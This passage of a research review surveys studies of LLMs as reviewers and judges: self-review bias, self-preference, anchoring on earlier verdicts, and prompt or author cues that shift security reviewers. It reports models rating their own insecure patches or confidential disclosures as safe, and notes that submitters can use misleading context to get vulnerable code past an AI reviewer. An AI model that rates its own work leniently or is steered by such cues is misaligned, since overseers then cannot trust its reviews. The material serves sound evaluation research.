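This is better evidence for isolation than Cross-Context Review provides, because the reviewer and the work stay the same and the outcome measures discrimination. However, the AUROC figures describe one example rather than an average over ten models, and the paper is inconsistent about which model did the rating. According to the text it was Claude Sonnet 4, but according to a figure caption GPT-5 rated its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's. If the caption is right, the table's two columns compare different reviewers, although the decline within the "own patches" column would still stand. An AUROC of 0.99 is remarkably high for a reviewer that reads code without running it, and the loss could be larger or smaller if a fresh reviewer's AUROC were lower to begin with.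 The conversations were short, so it is unknown how the bias develops over a long working session.

The researchers varied Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning budget on the insecure patches and found no consistent change in the bias. Longer reasoning weakened the bias in some cases, perhaps because the added text made the conversation less like the one in which the model had written the patch.

The bias can also be extreme in individual cases. In a simulated email task, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document at 9 or 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the conversation showed the disclosure as its own action. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

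### Testing a self-reviewer on stored examples

A developer who wants to know whether a model can review its own code will probably test it on a stored set of patches with known outcomes, since the set is easy to reuse and identical for every model. Because the model did not write these patches, the test measures the condition in the right-hand column of the table, even if the developer pastes them into the assistant turn to imitate self-review. The AUROC in that column is 0.99 in both positions that imply authorship, compared with 0.92 or 0.89 when the model reviews its own patches.

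An approval threshold chosen on such a test will also be wrong. Suppose the developer sets it to let through 5% of failing patches. Under the bell-curve assumption, if only the failing patches' ratings rise, a fall in d′ from 3.3 to 2.0 means the same threshold will approve about 37% of failing patches in use. That figure is only an illustration, because real scores out of ten don't follow bell curves closely. The developer could avoid the problem by testing each model on its own recent work, or by moving the work into a new conversation before asking for the rating.

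It is unclear how a model recognizes its own patch. Position can't be the whole explanation, since another model's patches in the same position gained little or nothing. The model also doesn't need to see the reasoning that led to the patch, because the bias persisted after the researchers removed that reasoning. The wording or style of the code may be enough.

In 200 fixed scenarios about using a computer, models rated actions they had not taken as less risky when the conversation attributed those actions to them. The results for essays the models had not written are harder to interpret. The paper's text describes shifts in the models' own favour as more common, but its ranking by average shift labels seven of the ten models as self-critical.

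### Stating who wrote the work

Khullar and colleagues also tested stating authorship in the prompt instead of implying it by the patch's position in the conversation. In new conversations, they presented the insecure patches as the model's own, as another model's, or without mentioning an author. A given model's average ratings under these prompts typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale, so stating authorship seems to have little effect by itself. Moving the patch into an assistant turn had a much larger effect.

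Five months later, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, reported that labels do matter. To remove the clues that writing style gives about authorship, they had judges rate selections of story elements instead of prose. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 elements from a shared list of 200, and repeated the exercise 30 times. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities. In the main experiment, the researchers matched selections that a judge had scored alike without labels, and presented each one both as "your own selection" and as the work of "another language model".

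The label "your own selection" raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with "another language model". It made no difference whether the label was true. Six of the ten judges scored a selection above its unlabelled rating when it was labelled as their own and below that rating when it was labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores, for work labelled as its own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them, for work labelled as another model's.

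The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions. A shift of 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range, and half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5%. Khullar and colleagues called the effect of a label weak because they compared it with a much stronger effect, whereas Chae and colleagues compared it with zero. The label could therefore have had an effect of about the same size in both studies.

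The tasks also differ. An insecure patch contains a flaw that the judge can point to, but there is no correct answer to how original a list of story elements is, so a judge with no firm opinion may rely on the label. Chae and colleagues' second experiment partly supports this idea. When judges rated full research proposals, which gave them more to assess, the label "your own" raised the overall score by only 0.2 on a ten-point scale. It raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered them for feasibility, so it did not simply make judges more generous. Because none of the tasks in this study has correct answers, the results show that a label changes scores, but can't show whether it makes a judge worse at separating good work from bad.

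A label that denies authorship may have more effect than one that asserts it. Kumaran and colleagues repeated their experiment with city latitudes, but told Gemma 3 12B that the first answer came from a different model of similar size. The gap between visible and hidden answers disappeared. The model changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. They concluded that the model keeps an answer because the answer is its own, not merely because it is visible.

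This result is compatible with Khullar and colleagues' finding. All their stated labels accompanied patches in the user's message, where there was no bias to remove, so they tested whether a label can create the bias, while Kumaran and colleagues tested whether one can cancel it. If cancelling works for code as it did for latitudes, a developer who has to review within one conversation could reduce the bias by attributing the draft to another model. But this could also bias the review against the draft, since most of the judges in Chae and colleagues' study marked work down when they believed it came from elsewhere. A new conversation with no statement about the author avoids both problems.

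### Volunteering a correction, giving a rating and accepting an edit

Tsui found an average self-correction blind spot of 64.5%, using planted errors rather than the models' own. This looks like a much larger case of the same phenomenon, but according to Khullar and colleagues, planted work should produce little bias.

The explanation is probably what each experiment asked the model to do. In Tsui's simplest example, the user asks what one plus one is. When "The answer is 3" appears in the assistant's turn, the model just ends its turn, but when the same words appear in the user's message, it replies that the answer is 2. The user never asks the model to check anything, so the experiment measures whether the model volunteers a correction. A model that has apparently finished answering has little reason to continue, while one that receives a false statement from a user has to respond to it.

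One of Kumaran and colleagues' control experiments supports this reading. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two numbers was even, replaced its answer with the wrong one, and invited it to give a final answer. It changed the planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers. So a model can correct an obvious error presented as its own when a user gives it the opportunity. A reviewer always has that opportunity, which makes 64.5% a poor estimate of how many faults a model would miss in an explicit self-review.

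Tsui's work is more useful for its evidence about the mechanism. In two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, Tsui recorded the model's internal activity at the last token of each error, once with the error in the assistant's turn and once with it in the user's. The average difference between the two recordings gives a direction in the model's internal representation. When Tsui subtracted this direction while the model processed an error in its own turn, the model corrected more errors. Random changes of the same size generally did not have this effect. A direction calculated on one set of problems also worked on the others. The turn marker therefore has a causal effect on correction, at least in these models. Tsui calls this an effect of conversational role rather than authorship, because moving the error to the user's message also changes its place in the sequence of turns.

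The blind spot depends heavily on training. When Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples that contained errors and corrections, the blind spot shrank by 76.0%. In models trained to reason at length before answering, it was small or negative, so the 64.5% average is a poor guide to current reasoning models. The rating bias that Khullar and colleagues found did persist in reasoning models, which further suggests that the two experiments measure different things.

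*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tests whether models resist good edits to their own drafts. The writing tasks had rules that a program can check, such as using only capital letters or including a certain word. After a model wrote a draft that broke a rule, the researchers found a small edit that, according to the program, fixed the fault without breaking another rule. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in its original conversation, and a different model made the same decision in a new one.

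Across 85 drafts by four mid-tier models, the models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of the good edits and fresh models rejected 20.4%. The difference was −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7), so there is no sign that models defended their own drafts. An earlier pilot with stated labels gave a similar result, with models accepting 44.3% of edits to "a draft you wrote" and 43.5% of edits to another model's draft.

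This is good evidence that models are not stubborn about simple edits to their own drafts, but Guey and Bougault point out a flaw in the comparison. The fresh reviewer always came from a different model family, and some families are stricter than others. Models rejected between 13.7% and 17.5% of edits to their own drafts, while fresh models rejected between 8.8% and 43.6%, depending on whose drafts they read. Comparing an author with a strict fresh reviewer could therefore hide some of the author's defensiveness. The study also offered only good edits, so a model that accepted every edit without reading it would have scored perfectly. The results therefore measure willingness to accept correction, and testing judgement would require bad edits as well.

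The task also left the reviewer less to do, because an edit identifies the passage that may be at fault and provides an alternative, and the model can see whether the required word is now there. In the latitude experiments, the model could not check the contrary advice it received, and seeing its first answer did matter. Gemma switched after 39.2% of contradictions when it could see that answer and after 85.0% when it could not. A self-reviewer reading an unmarked draft gets no contrary advice, which is closer to the conditions in which Khullar and colleagues found inflated ratings.

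### Preferring one's own text

To test for self-preference, researchers give a judge two answers, one of which it wrote, and see which it chooses, rather than changing how the conversation presents one piece of work. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng made the idea prominent in 2024. In their experiments on news summaries, models that were better at recognizing their own summaries also favoured them more.

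A model may choose its own answer because the answer is better, which makes bias hard to measure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, corrected for this by having three other strong models judge the same pairs. Their bias score is the rate at which a judge picks its own answers minus the rate at which the outside judges pick them. Small models were far more biased than large ones. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, scored 41.7 percentage points, and the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1.

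But a judge with no ability at all would also get a high score. If the outside judges preferred a weak model's answers 10% of the time, and the weak model chose by tossing a coin, its bias score would be 40 points. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this problem. They took cases in which the judge's own answer was the worse of the two, and replaced it with an equally unsuccessful answer from another model. The excess preference for the judge's own work is then

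Δ = Pr(judge picks its own bad answer) − Pr(judge picks another model's bad answer)

with the same better answer as the opponent each time. A judge that is merely confused by a hard question will pick both bad answers equally often, and Δ will be zero.

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured exceeded this control. On a set of general requests, the smallest Qwen2.5 model picked its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time, but its excess over the control was −0.2 points, so it was choosing roughly at random. The 32-billion-parameter version picked its own inferior answers only 22.3% of the time, yet its excess was 11.9 points. These figures, which come from Chen and colleagues' published responses, reverse the conclusion that larger models are less biased. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the news-summary experiments, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5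 chose their own inferior summaries about 20 points less often than other models' inferior summaries. The largest Qwen2.5 model still showed self-preference on multiple-choice knowledge questions, with an excess of 19.3 points.

Other controlled comparisons also suggest that the bias is not universal. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared only answers that two outside judges had scored almost equally. Of 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed little preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest preference against its own work. The baseline that Yang and colleagues subtract to remove the influence of style and length can't do so, because it measures only how often a judge makes the same choice between two other models' answers when their order is swapped. A judge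 that favours long answers and also writes them will therefore appear to favour itself, even if it can't tell which answer is its own.

Taste seems to account for some of the effect. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in a common style, the bias score of one version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Chae and colleagues' experiment used story elements, with no prose from any model, and seven of ten judges gave their own unlabelled selections higher average scores. This preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings for each quality they rated on two adjacent scores.

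Context isolation may not remove this kind of preference, because a new session changes neither the draft's wording nor the style the reviewer favors. Rewriting the draft in a neutral style before the review might help, but the rewriting model could also fix the faults the reviewer is supposed to find, or add new ones.

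## A checker that has an earlier audit in its context

A model that checks several pieces of work in one conversation has its earlier reviews in its context. Those reviews concern other work, so they contain no defence of the current draft. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) tests whether the earlier reviews still affect the model's verdicts.

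### The same request after different histories

The experiment used ProcessBench, a collection of maths problems with step-by-step solutions in which human annotators marked the first wrong step, if there was one. A model audited each solution and returned a short structured report with a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". The main comparison used 465 solutions in which the annotators had found no error, so any verdict of "incorrect" was a false alarm. The model audited each one eight times with some randomness, because a single deterministic verdict could hide a small change in how readily the model objects.

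In the baseline, the model received only the audit request. In the main condition, the same request followed an exchange about a different problem, in which the model had audited a solution and then, when asked, written a corrected one. A program confirmed that the request, including the problem, steps, instructions and output format, was byte-for-byte identical in both conditions. A difference in verdicts could therefore come only from the earlier exchange.

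Any extra text might have changed the verdicts, so Mazaheri and Mazaheri also tested a filler exchange, in which they asked the model to restate a maths problem in its own words without solving it. The filler was about as long as the audit exchange it replaced and did not mention errors, review or repair.

| Model | False alarms with the request alone | Change from adding filler | Change from audit and repair, compared with filler |
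|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.5% | +1.58 points | −4.00 points |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.2% | −0.18 points | −3.59 points |
| Ministral-3-14B | 69.1% | −0.30 points | −8.83 points |

The table gives results for the main wording of the request. The researchers also tried four other wordings, and the earlier audit lowered the false alarm rate in all 15 combinations of model and wording, by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points. The models answered without extended reasoning in these tests. When the two Qwen models could reason first, they raised false alarms on only about 6% of sound solutions, and the earlier audit still cut that rate by a little under a fifth.

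The 15 combinations come from models chosen because they were easy to influence. Before the experiment, the researchers tested five candidates with sentences urging leniency or strictness, and dropped two Gemma models whose verdicts barely changed. In one of these, Gemma-4-31B, the earlier audit increased false alarms by 1.58 points.

### Fewer objections or better judgement

Calculating d′ (discrimination) and c (the threshold for objecting) requires solutions with errors as well as sound ones, so Mazaheri and Mazaheri ran the same conditions on 929 separate solutions with errors, matched to the sound ones by source.

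The next table compares the request alone with the version in which the audit and repair appear as the model's own replies. The last two columns are calculated from the rounded rates using the standard formulas.

| Model | Sound solutions flagged | Faulty solutions flagged | Change in d′ | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.5% → 15.7% | 90.8% → 90.5% | +0.09 | +0.06 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.2% → 19.7% | 90.1% → 88.5% | +0.03 | +0.10 |
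| Ministral-3-14B | 69.1% → 62.6% | 96.9% → 95.7% | +0.03 | +0.16 |

All three models flagged fewer solutions of both kinds, as they would with a higher threshold. c rose in all 15 combinations, and 13 of the increases remained significant after correction for multiple tests. No change in d′ was significant. Mazaheri and Mazaheri conclude that the earlier audit moved the criterion and had no detectable effect on discrimination.

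The test for a change in d′ is less sensitive than the test for a change in c, though. When the two sets of solutions vary independently, the standard error of a change in d′ is exactly twice that of a change in c, so the change in d′ has to be twice as large to reach significance. The change in d′ was positive in 13 of the 15 combinations, and for Qwen3.6-27B in the table it was larger than the change in c. These results are compatible with a small improvement in discrimination.

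The run with reasoning on supports the researchers' conclusion better. In that run, c rose by 0.087 and 0.058 in the two Qwen models, while d′ changed by −0.005 and +0.007. The confidence intervals still allow changes in d′ of up to about 0.09 in either direction, but the estimates no longer suggest an improvement.

### Whether the leniency helped

One author read 50 of Ministral's baseline false alarms to check whether they pointed to real weaknesses that the annotators had let pass. In 41 cases (82%) the objection was wrong. Eight were defensible on a stricter reading, and one probably exposed a mistake in the annotation. One objection confirmed that five trees, each producing six lemons a year, make 300 lemons in ten years, but called the units logically inconsistent.

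The sampled false alarms came from the baseline, not specifically from those that disappeared after an earlier audit. But objections to arithmetic and algebra made up 97% of the reduction, and none of the 21 such objections in the sample was defensible, so the earlier audit seems to have removed mostly bad objections. Balanced accuracy (the average of the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of sound solutions passed) rose in all 15 combinations, although only six of the increases were significant.

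For these checkers, a fresh context would have removed an irrelevant influence but made the verdicts slightly worse on average. Whether the extra leniency is worth having depends on how bad a missed fault is compared with a false alarm. If half the solutions are faulty, the figures in the table imply that leniency is better for Ministral as long as a missed fault is less than about five times as bad as a false alarm. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the limit is about twice as bad. With reasoning switched on, balanced accuracy did not rise detectably.

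A developer who wants a more lenient checker would do better to set the threshold deliberately than to rely on whatever the model did last. Instructions can do this, but their effect varies by model. A sentence stating that errors were rare and that reviewers were criticised more for false alarms than for missed errors lowered Ministral's false alarms by 13.9 points. It lowered Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's by only 1.8 points, which is not distinguishable from zero, although an earlier audit did affect that model. Telling a checker that someone would repair the solution afterwards also had side effects. In the Qwen models, such statements produced 13 significant changes in d′, all downward.

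### A history of approvals or rejections

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), a study of accumulated message effects, appears to predict the opposite result. Over 84,088 calls, 12 models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a piece of code was ready for production or a forum comment was appropriate. They saw each item either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier evaluations of other items. The answers in each history were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split. Temkit reports that models drift towards the prevailing answer and that negative histories have the stronger effect.

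On that account, a checker that has just found an error should become stricter. Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested this by replacing the earlier audits with audits of faulty solutions. Ministral became even more lenient. Its false-alarm rate was 5.6 points lower than after the ordinary audits, and it was lower in all five wordings. The other two models showed no consistent difference. The manipulation largely failed in Qwen3.6-27B, because 37 of the 50 supposed repairs still ended by declaring the solution correct.

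The two studies may not disagree. Temkit's bias score for a one-sided history is the change in the share of answers that match the history's majority answer, so a positive score means conformity. Mostly positive histories scored +0.053 and mostly negative ones −0.113. By this definition, a mostly negative history made the next "no" about 11 percentage points less likely. Temkit interprets the negative score as a push towards "no", which contradicts the formula.

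Two other results in the paper agree with the formula but don't depend on it. GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B gave "yes" probabilities of 13% and 14%, respectively, when they saw code alone, and higher probabilities after both positive and negative histories. Nano also rejected five borderline forum comments in all ten attempts when it saw them alone, but approved them in all ten after a mostly negative history. If the formula describes the scores correctly, both studies found that earlier evaluations made models more lenient, especially when those evaluations were negative.

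Temkit's filler experiment also resembles the maths result. When 50 trivia questions replaced a balanced history of evaluations, the score moved from −0.30 to −0.05 for Nano and from −0.45 to −0.18 for Llama. Earlier evaluations had much more influence than the trivia, although Llama's score still shifted noticeably after the trivia.

Contrast may explain the leniency after a negative verdict, since a sound solution may look better next to a faulty one. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of an earlier verdict and the facts of its case separately. They showed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a refund policy, a borderline request and three past cases. When the past cases were near-copies of the request, changing their recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approval by 41.7 points. Changing the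 facts had the opposite effect. With no decisions shown, approval was 26.2 points lower when the past cases deserved approval than when they deserved denial.

In a separate run, where the past cases were near-copies of a different request, the effect of their recorded decisions shrank to 9.0 points, but the contrast between strong and weak cases was still 22.3 points. An audit of an unrelated problem is more like this run, so the contrast effect could be larger than the effect of the earlier verdict. This explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because most of the contrast came from strong cases lowering approval, and weak cases did not detectably raise it. When the model had decided three clear-cut cases itself earlier in the conversation, the contrast was 9.4 points and not statistically significant.

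### An author's account of its own checking

A reviewer may also receive the author's description of how it checked its work. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that more detailed descriptions made some reviewers reject correct work more often. Developers might worry about the opposite error, that a confident description would make a reviewer accept incorrect work.

Their 19 tasks each asked for a restaurant that met several requirements. An assistant recommended either a suitable restaurant or one that failed a single requirement, and the reviewer always saw a customer review that revealed any failure. Five models made 4,551 usable judgements. The researchers kept the recommendation and evidence fixed and varied the procedural trace, which was the assistant's account of the steps it had supposedly taken. The versions ranged from no trace, to a short summary, to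 an account that went through each requirement, to one that also claimed the assistant had double-checked a particular requirement. When the recommendation was wrong, the restaurant failed the requirement that the assistant claimed to have double-checked.

In the main comparison, the customer reviews did not say which restaurant they described. Pooled over the five models, false alarms rose from 39% with no trace to 60% with the fullest trace. The worst case was Qwen3-Next-80B, which rose from 58% to 96%. The increases were much smaller for Claude Opus 4.6 (22% to 30%) and 4.7 (26% to 37%), and neither trend was statistically significant. The pooled c fell from −0.94 to −1.58, a strong shift towards rejection, while d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.68.

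The criterion clearly moved, but the d′ figures are weak evidence that discrimination stayed the same. The reviewers caught almost every bad recommendation in every condition. With no trace they missed 1.4%, or about four out of 285, and with the fullest trace they missed none. The estimate of d′ therefore depends heavily on a few misses and on the statistical correction for rates of 100%. The decisive evidence was always visible, so the experiment also couldn't test whether a persuasive trace hides a subtle error.

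About 60% of the reasons given for false alarms were that the reviewer couldn't tell which restaurant a customer review described. Adding the restaurant's name to each review eliminated this complaint and cut Qwen3-Next-80B's false alarms with the fullest trace from 96% to 65%. Longer traces still increased false alarms in the three open models, partly because the reviewers rejected recommendations when no customer review confirmed a requirement, and a detailed trace contains more claims to confirm. The prompt may have encouraged these rejections by warning every reviewer that the assistant was sometimes wrong and telling it to verify claims.

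### Predicting the effect of leftover context

These experiments suggest that whether leftover text makes a checker more lenient or stricter depends on what the text is about. Completed reviews of other work probably make a checker more lenient, if the reading of Temkit's scores above is right. An author's account of checking the same work can make a checker stricter, at least when the checker's instructions encourage suspicion. The evidence is too narrow to support a general rule, since it comes from maths solutions, short yes-or-no judgements and restaurant recommendations. The results also varied between models, and some hardly changed or changed in the opposite direction.

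A checker that sees an earlier verdict on the same work tends to move towards that verdict. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight models to score fixed texts from 0 to 5, with or without a note that the text was a revision and had previously received a randomly chosen failing score. The note lowered the scores given by seven of the eight models, by up to 0.71 points. The effect was weakest for code review, at 0.05 points on average. In a follow-up on one model and task, a warning to disregard the note did not reduce the effect. A developer who sends a revised draft back for review should therefore leave out the old score, even if the reviewer needs to know what was wrong.

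In Temkit's data, the less consistently a model answered a question when it saw the item alone, the more its answer tended to shift when earlier evaluations were in its context (a rank correlation of 0.47). Five earlier evaluations had about as much effect as 50.

Average performance can hide such changes. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five small open models judge 25 items per prompt, then shuffled the same items into new batches. When the models graded short answers and identified harmful comments, 11% to 22% of their decisions changed with the batch. Yet discrimination, measured by AUROC, stayed within 0.033 of its value when the models judged items one at a time.

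## Telling a security reviewer to look for faults

In Mazaheri and Mazaheri's maths experiment, an earlier audit changed how readily a checker objected but had no detectable effect on its ability to tell correct work from incorrect work. Developers usually try to influence a reviewer more directly, by asking it to look for faults. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested how such a request affects a model reviewing code for security flaws.

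The researchers gave eight models the same code and changed only the sentences before it. A system prompt always gave the model the role of security reviewer. The model had to state whether the code was vulnerable, name a line, and explain its verdict in at most ten words. One version of the request was to "verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines", and another was to "identify potential violations of secure coding guidelines". The main test set contained 435 vulnerable C and C++ snippets and 435 benign counterparts, so they could count both detections and false alarms.

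The experiment shows how much the wording of a request can influence a reviewer that already has a role. Every reviewer had the same role, so the experiment can't isolate the role's effect.

### "Verify" and "identify violations"

All eight models flagged more code when the request mentioned violations. GPT 5.2 flagged 11.49 percentage points more of the vulnerable snippets and 13.81 points more of the benign ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the increases were 16.89 and 23.36 points. For the other six models, they ranged from 5.6 to 30.4 points on vulnerable snippets and from 7.6 to 30.4 points on benign ones.

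The last two columns of the table show d′ (discrimination) and c (the threshold for objecting), calculated from the published rates with the standard formulas. Claude Sonnet 4.6's false-alarm rates follow from its recall, its precision and the reported change.

| Model and request | Vulnerable code flagged | Benign code flagged | Precision | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2, "verify" | 82.7% | 79.5% | 51.0% | 0.12 | −0.88 |
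| GPT 5.2, "identify violations" | 94.2% | 93.3% | 50.2% | 0.07 | −1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, "verify" | 75.5% | 68.4% | 52.5% | 0.21 | −0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, "identify violations" | 92.4% | 91.7% | 50.2% | 0.05 | −1.41 |

GPT 5.2 has a d′ of 0.12 under "verify" (z(0.827) − z(0.795) = 0.94 − 0.82) and 0.07 under "identify violations" (1.57 − 1.50). The threshold fell a long way in both models, and discrimination did not improve in either. d′ appeared to fall in both, but by no more than about one standard error, so the drops may be due to chance.

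The d′ values themselves are more surprising. GPT 5.2's have standard errors of about 0.10 and 0.13, so neither is distinguishable from zero. Half of the snippets were vulnerable, so flagging snippets at random would give a precision of 50%, and these reviewers did barely better. Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Small 3 even flagged benign snippets more often than vulnerable ones under both requests.

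This limits what the experiment can show about capable reviewers. Across all 48 combinations of model and cue, Shahriar and colleagues found that recall and false alarms rose and fell together almost one for one (a regression slope of 0.994), and they compare the cues to a volume knob. But a model that flags both kinds of code about equally often will show this pattern no matter what changes how often it flags code. The results are good evidence that asking for violations does not give a reviewer an ability it lacks, but weak evidence about how the same request affects a reviewer that can tell the two kinds of code apart.

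Some of the false alarms may also be reasonable answers to a slightly different question, because code can break a secure-coding guideline without being exploitable. Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge that verifying compliance and finding violations are different tasks. They used two pairs of prompts for each kind of cue to check that the effects did not depend on one phrasing. The other pair for this cue kept the task the same. One prompt began with a statement that correctly identifying safe code avoids delays, and the other with a statement that missing a vulnerability can lead to a security breach. Both then made the neutral request.

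The statement about delays lowered recall by an average of 25.4 points compared with the neutral request alone. The warning about breaches changed it by only 0.2 points, perhaps because models already associate security review with breaches. When the task wording changed, "verify" lowered recall by 3.5 points on average, while "identify violations" raised it by 16.1. On this evidence, developers can get more objections by asking for violations, without dwelling on the stakes, though many of the extra objections will be false.

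### A changed verdict without the actual flaw

A reviewer that calls vulnerable code vulnerable raises its recall, even if it has misunderstood the problem. Shahriar and colleagues read the explanations and found that models often changed a verdict to "vulnerable" and then described a flaw that did not exist.

The published count comes from GPT 5.2 and a different cue, a statement that a senior security engineer wrote the code. This cue made GPT 5.2 flag nine vulnerable snippets that it had passed under the neutral request. It identified the real flaw in two, was partly right about two more, and was clearly wrong about the other five. One of those five assumed that certain names in a file were unique and crashed if they were not. GPT 5.2 first passed this code because it "uses pointers to stable elements", but warned of a "potential dangling pointer" when told that the engineer had written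 it.

Nine cases are too few to estimate how common this is, and ten words may leave out something the model had detected. Shahriar and colleagues report the same behaviour in every model but don't give comparable counts. Still, the example shows that recall can overstate the value of a more suspicious reviewer. A developer who acted on the warning would change code that was fine and leave the crash unfixed.

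*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* reports a larger test of the same problem. The researchers gave five models short Python programs with known bugs and, when a model correctly rejected a program, checked whether its explanation matched the bug. On the HumanEval programs, GPT-4o's explanations matched the recorded symptom, such as incorrect output, in 98.2% of cases, but the type of bug in only 59.1%. Symptoms are easy to match, since most faulty programs produce incorrect output. GPT-4o also did the matching, so the figures depend partly on its judgement.

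### Descriptions of the author and earlier verdicts

Code review tools often show the model a change's title, description and author along with the code. Shahriar and colleagues tested the effect of the author's identity by attributing the same code either to a principal security engineer who used to work at Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, or to a newly hired junior developer.

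The five open models and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged more code when the junior developer had supposedly written it. Mistral Small 3 flagged 81.6% of the vulnerable snippets with no author named, 87.6% with the junior developer and 64.1% with the engineer, so most of the gap between the two labels came from flagging less of the engineer's code. False alarms rose about as much as detections, which should not happen if the models were only reading a beginner's code more closely, as a reviewer reasonably might.

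In another pair of descriptions, one author had a long record of efficient patches, and the other was a first-time contributor whose previous work had been rejected as inefficient. A record of writing efficient code is poor evidence about security, yet these descriptions had a larger average effect on the open models' recall in C and C++ than the security credentials did (24.2 points, against 18.5).

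The security credentials had the opposite effect on GPT 5.2, which flagged more code when the engineer was the author. It flagged 94.0% of the engineer's vulnerable snippets and 90.3% of the benign ones, compared with 89.6% and 84.5% for the junior developer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also flagged more of the engineer's code in Java and Python. In C and C++ its average difference was close to zero, but some individual verdicts still changed with the author. It flagged 12 vulnerable snippets only when the junior developer was the author and 15 only when the engineer was.

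Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged more snippets when an author was named, and which author it was made little difference. With no author named, it flagged 73.1% of the vulnerable snippets and 63.5% of the benign ones. With either the engineer or the junior developer named, those rates rose to about 83% and 79%, so comparing only the two authors would not have shown the increase.

Earlier verdicts had a stronger effect than author descriptions in most models. When the prompt said an automated analysis had marked the code "VULNERABLE" instead of "SAFE", Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 28.1 percentage points more of the vulnerable code and 32.4 points more of the benign code. In Llama 3.3 both increases exceeded 40 points. GPT 5.2 again moved the other way. Its recall was 9.3 points lower and its false alarm rate 10.9 points lower after "VULNERABLE" than after "SAFE". Mistral Small 3 also moved in the opposite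 direction to these explicit verdicts, but it moved in the same direction as a milder statement that the code had passed or failed pre-merge checks. Shahriar and colleagues have no explanation for the reversals, and a developer could hardly have predicted them.

A real scanner's verdict is evidence, so a reviewer may be right to take it into account. In this experiment, though, the researchers attached the same verdict to every snippet in a condition, so it carried no information. A developer who wants a second opinion also has a reason to withhold a real verdict, because if the reviewer leans towards the scanner's answer, combining the two counts the scanner's evidence twice.

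The cues had more influence where the flaw was hard to see. The choice of author changed recall by an average of 17.0 points for vulnerabilities that require following values or program state through the code, such as division by zero, and by 8.6 points for those with recognizable surface patterns. As in Temkit's experiments, less certain verdicts seem easier to change.

People who submit code can exploit such cues to get vulnerable code approved. Shahriar and colleagues tested whether a detailed instruction to judge only the code would prevent this. With misleading context and no such instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 45% of the vulnerable snippets it had previously detected. The instruction reduced this to 6%. The share fell from 33% to 9% for GPT 5.2 but rose from 16% to 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

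Shahriar and colleagues did not test removing the misleading text, a gap the conference's reviewers pointed out. In their reply, they argue that a change's description may explain its purpose, so removing it could make the review worse. They suggest judging security without the description, then using it to check whether the code does what its author intended.

### Asking for explanations and repairs

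The models in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* could tell correct code from buggy code fairly well, so their results are more informative about capable reviewers. Each programming task came with one correct and one buggy program. The study used three prompts, none of which told the model to be harsh. The direct prompt asked only whether the program met the requirement, a longer one also asked for an explanation, and the fullest asked for an explanation and corrected code if the answer was no.

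On the 164 HumanEval tasks, GPT-4o rejected 43 correct programs with the direct prompt and 120 with the fullest one. With the fullest prompt, it also stopped accepting the four buggy programs it had accepted with the direct prompt. If half of the programs a developer receives are faulty, the fullest prompt is better only if a missed bug is at least 19 times as bad as a false alarm. On a larger set of tasks, GPT-4o's false rejections rose from 184 to 451, while its mistaken approvals fell from 19 to almost none.

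Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 26.2% of correct HumanEval programs with the direct prompt and 36.0% with the fullest one. Its rejection rate for buggy programs rose from 97.6% to 99.4%. Its c fell from −0.67 to −1.07. Its d′ rose from 2.61 to 2.86, but that increase depends on three buggy programs and is well within the margin of error. The change is therefore mostly a lower threshold for rejecting programs, this time in a reviewer that is good at telling buggy programs from correct ones.

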